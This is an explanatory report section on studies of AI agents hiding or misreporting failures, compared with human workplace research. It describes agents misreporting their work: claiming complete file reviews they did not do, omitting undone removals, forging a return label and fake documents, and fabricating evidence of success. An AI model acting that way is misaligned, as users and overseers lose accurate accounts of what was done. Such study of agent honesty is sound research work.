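A leader who never blames or threatens anyone may still hear about few failures if she rewards only success. Suppose an employee earns a bonus of 10 for every project he reports as finished and nothing for one he reports as failed. One false claim in five is discovered, and he then loses only the bonus. A false claim is worth 8 on average, and an honest failure report is worth 0. He has as much to gain from lying as he would under a manager who paid no bonuses and fined people 8 for admitting failure.

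The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. The pressure category includes time limits, strict requirements and high stakes as well as penalties. Xu and colleagues also used different tasks for each condition, so the pressure tasks may have been easier to report on honestly. And they had no common scale for matching the size of a threat to the size of a reward.

Safety training may also explain why pressure came last. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues started with tool-use tasks that offered an incentive, then added pressure, a conflict and an opportunity, in that order. Claude Opus 5 gave deceptive reports in 58.7% of runs with the incentive alone, but in only 19.3% with all four conditions. Its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The researchers suggest that several inducements together make the manipulation obvious, while a single incentive can look like an ordinary part of the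 job. If so, a model may recognize a blunt threat as manipulation more readily than a bonus. This is only a possibility, because the experiment covered one model and one order of adding conditions. But it is a reason not to apply the ranking to employees, who can rarely refuse a job because their boss sounds threatening.

The effect of pressure also varied greatly between models. In the coding tasks with added pressure, the rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3-Flash were almost 73 points apart. The results show that AI agents often misreport failures when nobody has threatened them, but not whether a threat or a reward of equal size matters more, for agents or for people.

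### Threats in everyday tasks

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on errands in simulated email, shopping, payment and music apps. They made 477 variants of 257 tasks, adding pressure through messages, altered files, faulty tools or limits on how often the agent could use a service. A judge compared what the agent told the user with what it had seen and done. Among the runs the judge could decide, the share with deceptive reports ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

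In one task, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It added the songs, then received a notice that threatened its future eligibility, and abandoned the removals. It marked the job complete and told the user about the additions, without mentioning that it hadn't removed anything. What it said was true, but the user would have thought the whole job was done.

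This is what we would expect if threats discourage disclosure, but one case can't show that the agent would have been more open without the threat. The totals can't show this either, because Zhang and colleagues published the number of deceptive runs for each type of pressure without adjusting for how many variants used it. Only 14 of the 477 variants threatened the agent's future eligibility, while 190 used orders from someone in authority. If agents misled the user in 10% of runs in both categories, there would be 19 cases under authority and one or two under threats to eligibility. The categories also overlap, since one message classed as an authority directive warned that anyone who changed a playlist before a meeting would be removed from the project.

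Each variant has a matching version without the pressure, and comparing the two could show how much the pressure adds. But the rates of 0% to 24.84% come from the versions with pressure, so those rates alone can't distinguish its effect from the agents' usual behavior.

One follow-up experiment gives a hint about those habits. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had misled the user after receiving an authority notice at the start, and reran them with the notice arriving later. When it arrived at turn 2, the agent misled the user in 12 of the 23 runs that the judge could decide. Some of this drop was bound to happen, because the researchers had picked only tasks in which the agent had misled the user the first time. When they scheduled the notice for turn 15, six runs were still deceptive, but four of those showed no sign that the notice had reached the agent.

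Another task shows why removing threats may not be enough to make agents report honestly. The user wanted to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent reported the problem, while another made its own "return label", emailed it under the original filename and reported success. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task, so training on such scores would favour the false report.

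### Hidden failures without a threat

The strongest evidence that agents omit failures from their reports even when no one threatens them comes from long but ordinary tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running 12 models to review collections of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems. They applied no pressure, broke no tools and made sure the files would fit in each model's working memory. The instructions also asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review, so an agent that had skipped files had an obvious place to mention it.

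In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The standard was generous, because seeing a single distinctive line counted as having opened the file. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading:

| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Share |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed to have reviewed everything | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27.5% |
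| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that someone should look again.

These figures measure overclaiming, which isn't quite the same as hiding a known failure. An agent's record shows which files it opened, but the agent may not have checked that record before writing its report.

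Delegation makes this harder to judge. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to hand parts of the review to subagents or forbade it. Agents that had to delegate covered all the files more often. But when the Claude models' reviews were still incomplete, a larger share of their reports were misleading. The main agent may have passed on its subagents' claims without checking them, much as a manager relies on what her staff choose to tell her.

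OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after it had begun rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks, as described in the previous section. The models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. A model may learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped part of a possible one.

Agents also conceal failures they could hardly have missed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on 200 tasks with broken tools or missing files. The instructions contained no threats. When the tool for reading a file was broken, agents gave an answer without reporting the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-K2. In 45% of cases where the task was to download a document that didn't exist, they wrote a fake one and saved it without any sign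 that it was invented.

The instructions strongly affected how often agents reported failures. Guo and colleagues noticed that many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left little room for "I couldn't open the file". When they removed this requirement for three of the models, the average share of unreported failures fell from 90% to 57.5%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report any problems reduced concealment in the file-reading tasks from about 75% to 35%. Like the junior hospital staff whom Nembhard and Edmondson described, agents seem to need an explicit invitation to speak up.

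In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, again using older models. The agent fabricated evidence of success in 26% of these runs, and in 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after the point from which the run never recovered. So the agents were mostly covering up failures that had already happened, rather than failing because they had faked part of the work. Automatic tests of the finished work decided the score, so a false report couldn't have improved it.

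Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol appear in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare their results.

| Share of misleading reports | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, tool use, routine / added passage | 9% / 36% | 2% / 37% |
| Xu and colleagues, coding, routine / added passage | 20% / 64% | 2% / 32% |
| Xu and colleagues, long tasks, routine / added passage | 58% / 83% | 2% / 48% |
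| Zhang and colleagues, with pressure | 0% | 15% |
| Smyth and colleagues, no pressure, all runs | 36% | 56% |
| Smyth and colleagues, no pressure, incomplete runs only | 59% | 95% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks more honest in the coding and long tasks, and Claude Opus 5 looks more honest in the everyday errands and file reviews. The percentages aren't closely comparable across rows because the studies define a misleading report differently and use different judges, but the reversal suggests that an AI agent's honesty about failure depends heavily on the type of work. Studies with threats also don't necessarily find more concealment than studies without them, since GPT-5.6 Sol misled users most often when the task was long but involved no pressure.

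### Threats that agents read and reactions that people remember

When a manager humiliates a nurse's colleague, the nurse has to infer from that one event what the manager is like. An agent told outright that accurate reporting will have bad consequences for it doesn't have to infer this, so its response is weak evidence of how much it would infer from one harsh reply.

The closest human parallel is the auditors' scenario experiment, where the description of the partner made no significant difference to disclosure. The added passages, by contrast, changed the agents' reports a great deal. The agents' results are better evidence in one respect, because the agents wrote actual reports while the auditors only rated what they would do. But the agents' penalties were fictional, and some of their instructions told them what to write.

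No agent in these five studies saw how anyone had reacted to an earlier failure report. Zhang and colleagues mention a benchmark, LH-Deception, that comes closer, with long interactions in which the pressure changes over time. But changing the pressure isn't the same as thanking or blaming an agent for admitting a failure.

An experiment on remembered reactions would be fairly easy to run, because developers can let an agent keep notes from one task to the next. Suppose an agent reports that it couldn't open a file. In half the runs the user thanks it and supplies a working copy, and in the other half calls the report unacceptable. The agent then starts a second task and meets another failure, which the user can't see. If it discloses that failure in 60% of runs after thanks and 45% after blame, 200 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. To study onlookers, researchers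 could add the exchange to another agent's log for it to read before starting work. The drop in Dutch air traffic controllers' reports suggests that people learn from such second-hand evidence.

The experiment would also need trials in which the user discovered the first failure without being told. Scolding an agent for the failure itself might make it more careful, or more inclined to claim success whatever happened. Comparing these trials with those in which the agent was scolded after admitting the failure would show whether blame for *disclosing* has an effect of its own. Researchers would have to repeat the test on several training runs of the same model, because Feng and colleagues found that willingness to report failure can differ widely between them.
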